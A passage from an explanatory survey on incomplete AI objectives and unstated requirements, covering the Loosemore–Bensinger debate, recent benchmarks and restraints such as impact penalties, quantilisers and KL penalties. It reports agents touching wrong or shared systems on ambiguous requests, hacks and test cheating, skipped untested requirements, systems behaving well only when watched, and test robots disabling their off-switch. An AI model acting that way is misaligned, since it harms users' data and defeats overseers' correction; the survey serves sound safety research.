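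In an example borrowed from earlier work on AI accidents, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Somebody then puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward doesn't mention vases. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk round it. The law and local custom add an implied term to that contract, so a person who breaks the vase may lose the job, get a bad reputation, feel ashamed or have to pay for it.

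No simple rule such as "don't break things" could replace this implied term. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, nobody will mind about a broken vase, unless the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it would anger the gods, in which case they may mind very much. The worker has to predict what the people around them would condemn, and sometimes has to ask a lawyer.

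Prediction is only half of what the worker does, and a small calculation separates the two halves. Let $b$ be the number of boxes moved in a day, $s$ the disapproval that the carrier predicts, and $w$ the weight that the carrier gives to disapproval. The carrier maximises

$$b - ws.$$

Suppose the carrier can move 100 boxes by the straight path, which breaks the vase, with $s = 50$, or 95 boxes by a detour that upsets nobody. A carrier with $w = 1$ scores 50 on the straight path and 95 on the detour, so it takes the detour. Any weight above 0.1 gives the same result. If $w = 0$, the carrier takes the straight path and breaks the vase, however accurately it predicts the disapproval.

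A robot with $w = 0$ might still avoid breaking the vase if its owner would switch it off for doing so, since being switched off would mean fewer boxes. But it would then have a reason to be careful only when its owner was likely to find out, and understanding people better would help it judge when that was.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want robots that can predict what a community would condemn and that also count it as a loss. They think fines and loss of reputation would be hard to transfer to machines, but that guilt, which works inside the person, has a natural counterpart. Neither requirement looked easy to meet when they wrote in 2018, but language models have since become far better at predicting what people would condemn.

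### Knowing what was meant and acting on it

The argument over whether a system that understands what people mean will also act on it predates these models. Richard Loosemore argued online that a machine which couldn't tell "maximise human pleasure" from "put everyone on a dopamine drip" would be too confused about the world to become powerful. Rob Bensinger replied in 2013 that a powerful machine might understand what people meant and still not act on it. Loosemore then set out his case at length in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014).

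Loosemore rejects the assumption that a machine would reach a conclusion and then be unable to consider that its reasoning may have gone wrong. He calls this the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He argues that a very intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities contain errors and that it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers told it that the dopamine plan was a mistake, it would have excellent reasons to believe them.

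Understanding what people want doesn't necessarily change a system's plan. Suppose the automated system in the paperclip factory is 99% sure that the owner was picturing red clips of 1 mm wire. Its objective is still the number of clips, and the budget still buys either 8,333 of those or 62,500 thin, bare ones, so it makes the thin ones. Becoming 100% sure would change neither number. If the objective were instead the number of clips the owner would be happy with, the thin ones wouldn't count, and understanding the owner better would improve the system's choice.

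A comment in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* points out that the two sides are discussing different kinds of doubt. A machine can accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still have no way to regard its goal as mistaken. Loosemore shows that a clever machine would doubt its conclusions about the world, but Bensinger's argument requires only a machine that doesn't doubt its goal, and such a machine involves no contradiction.

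Bensinger's reply depends on when the designers set the objective. He says they write it early, while the machine is too simple to help and they don't fully understand human values. The machine later comes to understand those values better than they do, but it still pursues what they wrote. Telling it to adopt better values once it is clever enough doesn't avoid the problem, because the designers would have to define "better" at the start. Bensinger accepts that a machine that cared about its programmers' intentions would be safe, but he thinks building one is the original problem again.

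Loosemore proposes that a separate part of the program could check plans against what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this and objected that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this objection odd, because a machine that has to check with the programmers before it acts would have to ask them before rewiring their brains.

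They are describing different designs. If the machine maximises its programmers' satisfaction, rewiring their brains scores well. If it must check with them before any action, it has to ask before rewiring their brains too. Carlsmith draws the same distinction between refusing to lie and minimising the number of lies. Loosemore's design is safer, but it still needs a definition of "action" that covers subtler kinds of influence, such as how the machine words the question.

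Loosemore also doubts that anyone will build the kind of machine that worries Bensinger. He contrasts designs that reason logically from explicit goals with what he calls swarm relaxation, in which very many small elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints at once. No single statement of the goal can then go disastrously wrong. He points out that no logical machine has general intelligence, while about seven billion people, whom he counts as swarm relaxation systems, do.

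That was a reasonable bet in 2014, and today's language models are neural networks, which have much more in common with his second design. But he also claimed that even a badly designed logical machine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to be safe. This doesn't follow, because the machine would need a reason to redesign itself. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips would expect to make fewer of them if it began to care what its owner thought.

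### What language models change

In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that language models had weakened the older case. He focused on its defenders' claim that nobody could write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones. A language model comes close to being such a function. If asked whether blowing up a building is a good way to rescue somebody's mother, it will answer sensibly. Barnett didn't accuse the defenders of having predicted that AI would fail to understand people.

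In a May 2024 note at the head of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky complains that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble predicting human values. Barnett answered that he did not object to the story of the Outcome Pump on its own, but to the part it had played in a larger argument about what such a machine would have to want. So for much of the exchange, Yudkowsky was defending the essay while Barnett was criticising a conclusion that people had drawn from it.

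Both can be right about complexity. A program that can call a language model needs only one line to specify "prefer outcomes that this model rates highly", although the model itself may fill hundreds of gigabytes.

The remaining disagreement is about what happens when a powerful system uses those ratings as its goal. Yudkowsky argued that a rating function can't be attached to a machine directly. Something physical has to deliver the rating, such as a person pressing a button, and a capable machine could seize the button. Barnett expects people to stay in control of the process, because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one and simpler AI tools can help them.

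Barnett's argument therefore works only if the ratings stay accurate when a search is looking for whatever scores highest, which is much harder than answering ordinary questions well. Cross and colleagues' spiked function matched true utility almost everywhere but still led a strong optimiser to the worst state. Yudkowsky's argument requires either a search strong enough to find such spikes or a training process that leaves the system pursuing something other than what the ratings reward, and neither condition is about what the system understands.

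Defenders of Bensinger's position have added that training tends to correct false beliefs about chemistry, because a system that holds them will fail at chemistry, but doesn't correct wrong goals in the same way, because a system that has them may do every task just as well. One reply is that developers choose what to penalise. If a household robot throws coffee across the kitchen when someone asks for a cup, they can penalise that exactly as they penalise a wrong answer. This works where developers can see the bad behaviour. It doesn't help with a system that behaves well only because it expects to be penalised otherwise, since its training record would look the same as that of a system with the right goals.

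Carlsmith accepts that a system can have the concept of honesty without being motivated by it, but finds the order in which models learn things encouraging. Language models first train on a vast amount of human writing, so they have concepts such as "helpful" and "honest" before developers begin to shape their behaviour. Evolution, by contrast, couldn't have made our ancestors want to maximise their genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Carlsmith also complains that some pessimists count each strange model failure as evidence for their view but ignore the many times models behave well in new situations. Both kinds of evidence exist, and some of the best comes from studies that deliberately leave things out of a request.

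### How often models guess correctly

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, advising on trips and describing products. They wrote prompts that stated some of the requirements and left out others, then checked whether the models' answers met each one. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

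The models did best on format, at 70.7%. For example, they tended to begin with a summary without being told to. The figure was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about bad weather. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models to follow the more universal preferences by default. If so, some of these "guesses" involve no inference about the user, because the model is applying a default that many users happen to want.

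These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 newer models on 205 requests set in a simulated phone or similar device. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space. Deleting the largest old files frees the most space, but some of them may be the only copies of somebody's work. The agent could find this out by looking around first. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every unstated requirement in 48.3% of the requests.

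That figure comes only from scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, which leaves out all the requests that every model handles well. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter also counted a scenario as a failure if the agent missed one of several requirements. The figure therefore doesn't show that models misread half of what people ask them.

Small failures accumulate in real work for the same reason. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) examined 163 reports of problems in real software and found that they were missing an average of 4.53 important requirements each. If an agent guesses each requirement correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets them all right about 79% of the time. If it guesses each correctly 80% of the time, that falls to about 36%.

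It is harder to tell how much of an agent's failure comes from missing information and how much from lack of skill. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), where agents build whole projects from vague requirements, the best overall rate was 38.2%, but that figure reflects both causes. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separated them using 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks and GLM-5.3 Flash 5% when given only the client's incomplete request. With the full requirements, they completed 75% and 71%. Letting them question a simulated client first closed a little over half of the gap.

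So these two models could do most of the work once they knew what it was. But poor understanding doesn't explain the whole gap. Even a human freelancer couldn't have guessed some of the missing details, such as the exact form of the program's input and output, because knowledge of human values doesn't reveal arbitrary facts about one client.

### Consistent guesses can be wrong

Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that when a request has several reasonable readings, models often settle on one wrong reading and repeat it. Some software can therefore miss unclear requests, because it detects them by having a model write the same program many times and checking whether the results disagree.

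In one of their examples, someone asks for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote functions that returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the tests showed that the person wanted the largest whole number. Most human programmers would probably have made the same guess, so the fault is mainly in the request.

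This kind of repeated wrong reading affected about 3% of tasks in one standard collection, over 10% in another and 32% in a third. When the researchers used versions of the second collection with deliberately unclear descriptions, the rate rose above 50%. Repeating the request more often doesn't help much. If $k$ programs in a row behave identically, one can be confident at level $1-\delta$ that the chance of a different one is at most $\epsilon$, provided that

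$$k \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\epsilon)}.$$

With both $\delta$ and $\epsilon$ at 5%, that takes 59 identical programs. All 59 could still be wrong, because the calculation measures only how consistently the model produces the same program.

Different models can also settle on the same default. *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave models 120 logic problems without stating which of several rules for "not" applied. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer to every problem, while the open models varied a great deal. Two of the standard rules each matched 90 of the 120 answers that Sonnet and Sol shared. A developer who compared those two models might wrongly conclude that the problems had only one reading.

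A model's defaults also shift when the prompt or the model changes. In the study by Yang and colleagues, success on unstated requirements varied between prompts more than twice as much as success on stated ones. After a model update, success fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost double the rate for stated ones. Between two versions of GPT-4o released in 2024, for example, answers became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for this. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) also identifies missing instructions as a main reason small wording changes affect results.

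Stating every requirement to avoid gaps can make a language model less accurate. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy could drop by 19% as they added more requirements, because the models had trouble following so many at once. A longer objective doesn't cause this problem for an idealised maximiser, which takes every term into account.

All of this is like choosing between blue and green labels when the objective scores both colours equally. A language model usually breaks the tie with a habit from training. That habit suits people much better than alphabetical order would, but it may change with the next version.

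### When a wrong guess does damage

A system's guesses matter more when it acts on them. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents 69 routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting old branches of a project, and varied the wording of each request in 32 ways. They used fairly small models and switched off the usual confirmation before each action. Depending on the model and software, agents touched the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs.

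The main cause was uncertainty about which object the user meant. Among runs in which an agent acted, 67.9% were entirely safe when the user named the object exactly, but only 8.6% were when the user wrote something like "the old one" and several things fitted. A person couldn't have identified the right object from those words either, but could have stopped. Every combination of model and software acted in more than a third of the runs with these ambiguous requests.

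Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). A careful engineer would hesitate far more in the first case. Ji and colleagues suggest that rewarding completed tasks trains agents to act, and that holding back is a separate skill. In terms of the vase example, the agents behaved as if possible disapproval had very little weight. But these small models may instead have failed to detect the danger, and the study doesn't separate the two explanations.

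*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models were similarly ready to answer plain questions even when information was missing. When the researchers removed the thing that a question referred to, models asked what it was or declined to answer only 33.7% of the time. In 97 cases, a model answered the complete question correctly and the incomplete one wrongly, while the reverse happened in 20 cases.

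### Requirements that a model knows and doesn't meet

The dispute between Loosemore and Bensinger suggests a more direct test, which is to ask a system what the user wanted and compare its answer with what it does. METR did a small test of this kind when it asked o3 about one of o3's hacks, and o3 could evidently tell that the user wouldn't have wanted the hack.

Li and colleagues made the comparison on a larger scale. They let each agent finish questioning the client, then started two separate runs from the same conversation. In one the agent explained the requirements, and in the other it wrote the software. For each of the nine models tested, between 6.1% and 7.8% of the 512 requirements (roughly 31 to 40) had a correct explanation but code that failed.

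Most of these failures may have nothing to do with motivation, since a programmer can understand exactly what a program should do and still make a mistake writing it. More notably, an agent's code passed the relevant tests 86% to 91% of the time when the agent explained the requirement correctly, compared with 34% to 68% when it explained the requirement wrongly. On paid work with clear requirements, these models usually do what they understand the client to want.

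The incentives are different for requirements that nobody tests. *TestJack* suggests that agents may recognise such a requirement and skip it, because training on tests gives no credit for behaviour that the tests don't check. Developers also often tell agents to make as few changes as possible, which could have the same effect. The audit doesn't measure whether this happens. If it does, newer versions of a model could understand the unstated requirement better and still produce software that is just as incomplete.

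On these findings, Loosemore and Barnett were right that capable systems would understand most of what people leave unsaid, and such systems usually act on it. But Bensinger was right that a system can understand what people leave unsaid and not act on it, which seems to happen where training rewarded something else.

### How far language models are maximisers

Much of the older argument assumes a maximiser, and language models often don't behave like one. If someone asks a model for a paperclip design and doesn't mention thickness, the design will probably resemble the paperclips people have described in writing. The model doesn't compare every possible thickness by its effect on a score. Carlsmith observed in 2025 that when models had behaved badly, they were mostly pursuing recognisable goals, such as completing the task or being helpful. He had seen no especially worrying case of a model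 going rogue in pursuit of a strange long-term goal of its own.

A common argument is that more capable systems will become maximisers anyway, because agents that aren't maximisers can be exploited. Suppose an agent prefers red clips to blue ones, blue to green and green to red, and will pay a penny to swap a clip for one it prefers. A trader can offer it three such swaps in turn, collect three pence and leave it with the clip it started with. According to the argument, an agent that avoids all such traps must choose as if it had a utility function.

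This argument proves less than it seems to, because an agent can have odd preferences for years without meeting anyone who exploits them. Even if developers trained the oddities away, the argument, like the representation theorems, would allow any utility function. The function could score the agent's own conduct, such as how well it carried out each request in the ordinary way. An agent with that function would count as a maximiser and still make normal paperclips. It would make the wire as thin as possible only if its objective depended on the number of clips and left out how it made them.

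Developers can also build something close to a maximiser out of a model that isn't one. Suppose a language model proposes a sensible design for the paperclip factory 99% of the time and the thin, bare clips 1% of the time. Someone who asks it once will almost certainly get a sensible design. Now suppose a program asks it 500 times and keeps whichever design yields the most clips. The chance that at least one of the 500 is the thin, bare design is

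$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%,$$

and the program will pick that design whenever it appears. The model understands the owner exactly as well as it did before, but the program never asks it which design the owner would want.

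## Limiting how far a system changes what it was not told about

Several remedies leave the objective incomplete and restrain the optimiser instead. Some limit what the system may change in its surroundings. Others make it search less hard or keep its behaviour close to something people already trust.

### Holding the other features still

The most direct restraint is to forbid the system to alter anything its objective leaves out. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show what this would achieve. Divide a state $s$ into the features that the proxy includes, $s_J$, and the unmentioned ones, $s_K$, which start at $s_K^{(0)}$. Let the proxy be true utility with the unmentioned features frozen at their starting values:

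$$\tilde U(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K^{(0)}).$$

**Proposition 2.** If the unmentioned features stay at their starting values, then $U(s) = \tilde U(s_J)$.

The proof only substitutes the starting values $s_K^{(0)}$ for $s_K$, so any gain on the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. If the recommender system starts at $(4,4,4,4)$ and must keep diversity and well-being at 4, it can raise revenue and quality to 5.83 each. True utility rises from 16 to 19.66, whereas the unrestrained system ended at 14.14. The final utility is lower from a poor start. If all four features begin at 1, diversity and well-being stay at 1 and true utility reaches only 16 out of a possible 20.

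The proposition also assumes that the designers weigh the named features correctly. If the proxy gave revenue 100 times the weight of quality, the system starting from $(4,4,4,4)$ would gain only 0.33.

A more serious problem is that the system has to know which features to keep constant, and nobody could write a complete list of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the set as "presumably large and unknown". Neth adds that it may be impossible to keep a feature constant if nobody can measure it. Keeping a feature constant takes less knowledge than putting it in the objective, because the designers don't have to work out how much it matters, but they still have to think of it.

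Making even one paperclip uses up wire and warms the machine, so forbidding any change to what the objective leaves out wouldn't work either. Researchers have therefore looked for a general measure of change that they can use to penalise large disruptions heavily and small ones lightly.

### Penalties for closing off options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract an impact penalty from the reward at every step:

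$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

The function $d$ measures how far the actual state is from some baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the price of a deviation. Their measure depends on which states the system can still get to. Let $N_\pi(x;y)$ be the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $y$ when following policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions). The reachability of $y$ from $x$ is

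$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi E\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma_r = 1$, this is just the best available chance of ever getting there. Relative reachability is the average loss over all the possible states, $x_1,\dots,x_m$:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\left(0,\; R(s';x_i) - R(s;x_i)\right).$$

Suppose a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the way. The robot can stand in ten places, and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes 20 states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 20, since it can still break the vase. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only ten, so breaking it has a relative reachability penalty of 0.5.

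The robot earns 50 points for reaching the far side and loses one for each step. The direct route takes four steps and breaks the vase, while the detour takes six. Without a penalty, the direct route wins by 46 to 44. Now suppose the robot loses $0.5\beta$ points once for the breakage, with vases still left out of the reward itself. The detour then wins if $0.5\beta$ is more than the two-point gap, so $\beta$ must be above 4.

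The penalty mustn't prevent damage that the task requires, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. If a one-egg omelette earns 50 points and breaking the egg also closes off half the states, the robot will make the omelette for any $\beta$ below 100. So in this example the designers can choose $\beta$ from a wide range, 4 to 100.

Older methods checked only whether the system could get back to the baseline state, so they penalised breaking one vase as heavily as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability improves on this only modestly in this sort of room. Breaking $n$ vases makes a fraction $1 - 2^{-n}$ of the states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5 for the first vase and 0.999 for the first ten together. A robot that has already broken several has little reason to avoid breaking the next. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value being able to reach,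 perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback. That would partly bring back the original problem of finding out what people care about.

The measure also depends on how the designers describe the world. If their states record only where the robot is standing, breaking the vase makes no state unreachable.

### Choosing a baseline

Choosing the state to compare against is hard. If it is the robot's starting state, the robot may be penalised for changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached, so the robot takes the dish off the belt to avoid the penalty.

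Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had never acted solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in another test, the same comparison gave the robot a reason to undo its own work. The robot earned 50 points for saving a vase that was about to fall off a belt. Without the robot the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation for the rest of the run. The robot collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt.

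A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. Once the robot has saved the vase, the baseline includes the saved vase, so the robot has no reason to undo the rescue. However, comparing only the immediate results would miss delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase will break a few steps later, when the baseline already includes the vase on the belt. The penalty therefore has to compare forecasts of what would happen after the action and after doing nothing, assuming the robot does nothing more in either case.

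Penalising a system only for changes that would not have happened if it had done nothing can still go wrong. On a winding road, a self-driving car that does nothing will crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the car gets no penalty for spilling coffee while driving.

These 2018 experiments used a scale where 1 was the best possible behaviour. Relative reachability scored 0 in the restaurant with the starting-state baseline, and 0 in the vase test with the never-acted baseline and discounting. With the stepwise baseline, it did well in both tests and in a third, where the robot had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. The worlds were small enough for a program to consider every pair of states, which is impractical in much larger ones.

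### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method called attainable utility preservation. It gives the system some auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_n$, which can be random. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how well the system could do on $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. Then

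$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing),$$

and the system maximises

$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda\,\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}.$$

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, and a robot that does nothing could still score 10, 8 and 6 on them. The third goal involves vases, and breaking the vase would cut the score on that goal from 6 to 0. The penalty is therefore 6. Dividing it by the sum of the three original scores, 24, and multiplying by $\lambda = 0.67$ reduces the robot's reward by about 0.17. The robot goes around the vase unless the direct route adds more than 0.17 to its reward.

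The reasoning is that an action that damages many goals probably also damages the right one, even if it isn't among them. Turner and colleagues found that only five random auxiliary rewards were enough in their small test worlds.

The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the robot from preventing its own shutdown. If somebody is about to switch the robot off, doing nothing would leave it unable to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch would increase its ability to pursue nearly all goals. A penalty on losses alone would permit this, and in the experiments the versions with such a penalty did disable the switch. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage useful changes.

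The full method got the best outcome in all five of the 2019 tests, compared with three for relative reachability and two for an agent without a penalty. This isn't strong evidence that auxiliary rewards are better than reachability, because the version of relative reachability tested used the never-acted baseline and penalised only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass every test with their design choices.

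They also found that a robot with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the run and reduced every auxiliary score to zero, so the penalty cut the reward from 1 to $1-\lambda$, which is negative. They suggest starting with a high $\lambda$ and lowering it until the system does something useful. Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted the penalty to language-model agents in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They note that the original requires optimal scores for every auxiliary goal, offers no principled way to choose $\lambda$ and gives no guarantee about how often harm occurs.

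Impact penalties mainly protect things that already exist, such as vases and workers' fingers, and are much weaker at controlling the features of what the system makes. They would do little for the owner who wanted thick red paperclips, because making thin, bare ones uses up the same wire budget and leaves the rest of the factory looking much the same.

### Quantilisers

A designer can also leave the objective alone and have the system optimise it less. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser for this purpose. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a maximiser that has to make money on the stock market and whose objective doesn't include avoiding a crash.

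A quantiliser starts from a base distribution $P$ over plans, such as the plans that people would ordinarily use. It ranks them by score, keeps the best fraction $q$ and picks one of those at random, in proportion to its probability under $P$. If there are no ties at the cut-off, a plan $a$ has probability

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} P(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

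The formal definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) also covers ties, dividing the remaining probability among tied plans in proportion to $P$.

Now let $h(a)$ be the harm that a plan does, which is never negative. Since $Q(a)$ is at most $P(a)/q$ for every plan,

$$E_Q[h] = \sum_a Q(a)h(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a P(a)h(a) = \frac{1}{q}E_P[h].$$

So the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what it would be under the base distribution. If an ordinary plan has a one in a million chance of causing a disaster and $q$ is 0.01, the quantiliser's chance is at most one in 10,000. Nobody has to specify what the disaster is, or which features the objective omits. A maximiser has no such limit, because it always picks the highest-scoring plan, however rare that plan is under $P$.

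The drawback is that the quantiliser does only as well as a typical plan from the best 1%, so it can't be relied on for a problem that ordinary plans almost never solve.

The bound is also useless if the base distribution isn't safe enough. For example, the language model proposed a sensible paperclip factory 99% of the time and thin, bare clips 1% of the time. The thin design yields the most clips, so it makes up exactly the best 1%, and a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ always picks it. With $q = 0.1$, the quantiliser picks it one time in ten. Harm has to be much rarer than $q$ in the base distribution, so quantilising offers little protection against harmful behaviour that is already common there.

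The calculation also applies only to a single draw of a whole plan. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps in a row, each with an independent 1% chance under the base distribution, so the whole sequence has a one in a million chance. A quantiliser that chooses complete plans with $q = 0.01$ raises that to one in 10,000 at most. One that chooses each step separately could make all three steps certain, because it can multiply the chance of each step by 100.

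*Embedded Agency* raises practical doubts about quantilisers. It is unclear where a trustworthy base distribution would come from, or how to estimate its expected harm. Lowering $q$ will usually seem to improve performance while increasing the risk, possibly until the system suddenly fails. And a quantiliser that builds another system has no particular reason to make it a quantiliser too.

### Staying close to a base model

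Companies that train language models on human feedback commonly use a similar restraint. They start with a base model $\pi_0$ and penalise the new model $\pi$ for drifting away from it. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and training aims to maximise

$$E_\pi[U] - \beta D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0), \qquad D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)},$$

where $U$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best solution gives each answer $x$ a probability proportional to $\pi_0(x)e^{U(x)/\beta}$. This is the Boltzmann optimiser from the railway example, with $k = 1/\beta$.

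In that example the agent wrongly gave a train crash the top score of 1. With $k = 10$ and four equally likely starting states, it crashed the trains 70% of the time. If the base model had caused a crash only once in a million runs and split the rest equally between the other three states, the agent would have crashed them 0.0007% of the time. But how much a low base rate helps depends heavily on the size of the scoring error. At that same base rate, the agent would have crashed the trains 14% of the time if the crash had scored 2, and more than 99.9% of the time if it had scored 3.

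*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when such errors have no limit. The result depends on the tail of the reward's distribution under the base model. In a light-tailed distribution, the chance of a reward above $t$ shrinks at least exponentially as $t$ grows. In a heavy-tailed one it shrinks more slowly, so extremely high rewards are rare but not astronomically rare.

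Suppose a model gives mostly ordinary answers, but a fraction $10/t$ of its answers have a reward above $t$. This raises its average reward by about 10 or more, whatever $t$ is. The table shows the KL divergence when the base model's chance of exceeding $t$ is $t^{-2}$ (heavy-tailed) and when it is $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed).

| Reward $t$ | Share of such answers | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
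| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the model can get the same gain for almost no penalty by giving rarer and more extreme answers. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Nearly all of that model's answers are still the base model's, so if the extreme rewards come from errors, it is no more useful than before. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the model may be no worse than before either.

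More encouragingly, they also prove that relaxing the penalty raises true utility without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true utility, which is itself light-tailed but has no upper limit.

They tested two fairly small reward models to find out which case applies in practice. They sampled thousands of texts and also searched for ones that scored unusually well. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. Giving the best text from the search 1% of the time would have required more than 13 units of KL and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, they doubt that the errors are independent of true utility, and warn that future rewards could have heavier tails.

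Capping the reward rules out this failure, but it doesn't stop ordinary cheating. Suppose a coding model gets a reward of 1 for passing its tests and 0 for failing, and the base model already cheats in 1% of its answers. A model that always cheats, in the same ways as the base model, has a KL divergence from it of $\log 100$, or about 4.6. With $\beta = 0.01$ the penalty is 0.046, so constant cheating scores higher than the base model's behaviour if it raises the pass rate by more than about five percentage points. A KL penalty, like a quantiliser, works best against behaviour that the base model almost never shows.

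### Comparing where systems end up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the usual penalty measures the wrong kind of drift, because it compares the actions two systems choose in each situation, and small differences in actions can add up to a large effect. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a system gave slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy, and the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range.

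They propose comparing occupancy measures instead. A policy's occupancy measure $\mu$ describes how often it visits each state and takes each action there. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_0) = E_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi}{\mu_0} - 1\right],$$

which rises much faster when a policy visits states that the base policy hardly ever does. In the heavy-tailed column of the table above, it stays at about 100 in every row while the KL divergence falls towards zero. It isn't a complete cure, because with a heavier tail, such as $t^{-1.5}$, the chi-squared divergence would shrink as well.

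This measure comes with a guarantee. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $r$ across the situations that the base policy encounters. Let $\tilde G$ and $G$ be the improvements over the base policy in proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations. As long as the new policy does nothing that the base policy never does,

$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

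If $r = 0.8$, $\chi^2 = 4$ and the proxy has improved by 1.5, true reward has improved by at least 0.375. With the same $r$, if $\chi^2 = 25$ and the proxy has improved by 2.5, the lower limit is $-0.625$, so true reward may have fallen.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried the penalties in simulations that included traffic control and pandemic response. Here are the median true rewards, where higher is better and the traffic and blood sugar figures are in thousands:

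| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Blood sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Training on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented most of the damage, and the new one also captured most of the possible improvement in traffic and blood sugar. It brought far less improvement in the pandemic, where the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions. Staying near the base policy stopped the system from ignoring that cost to an extreme degree but didn't lead it to reduce the cost. The figures slightly overstate the benefit because they use the best penalty strength from a range of trials, and designers who can't measure true reward couldn't choose it that way.

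Comparing actions and comparing occupancy measures are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but the difference matters for agents that take many steps.

### Stopping early

True reward often rises before it falls, as it did in the overoptimisation curves for language models, so another remedy is to stop optimising the proxy before the fall begins. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran many small simulations with random rewards. In 19.3% of them, optimising the proxy further eventually reduced the true reward.

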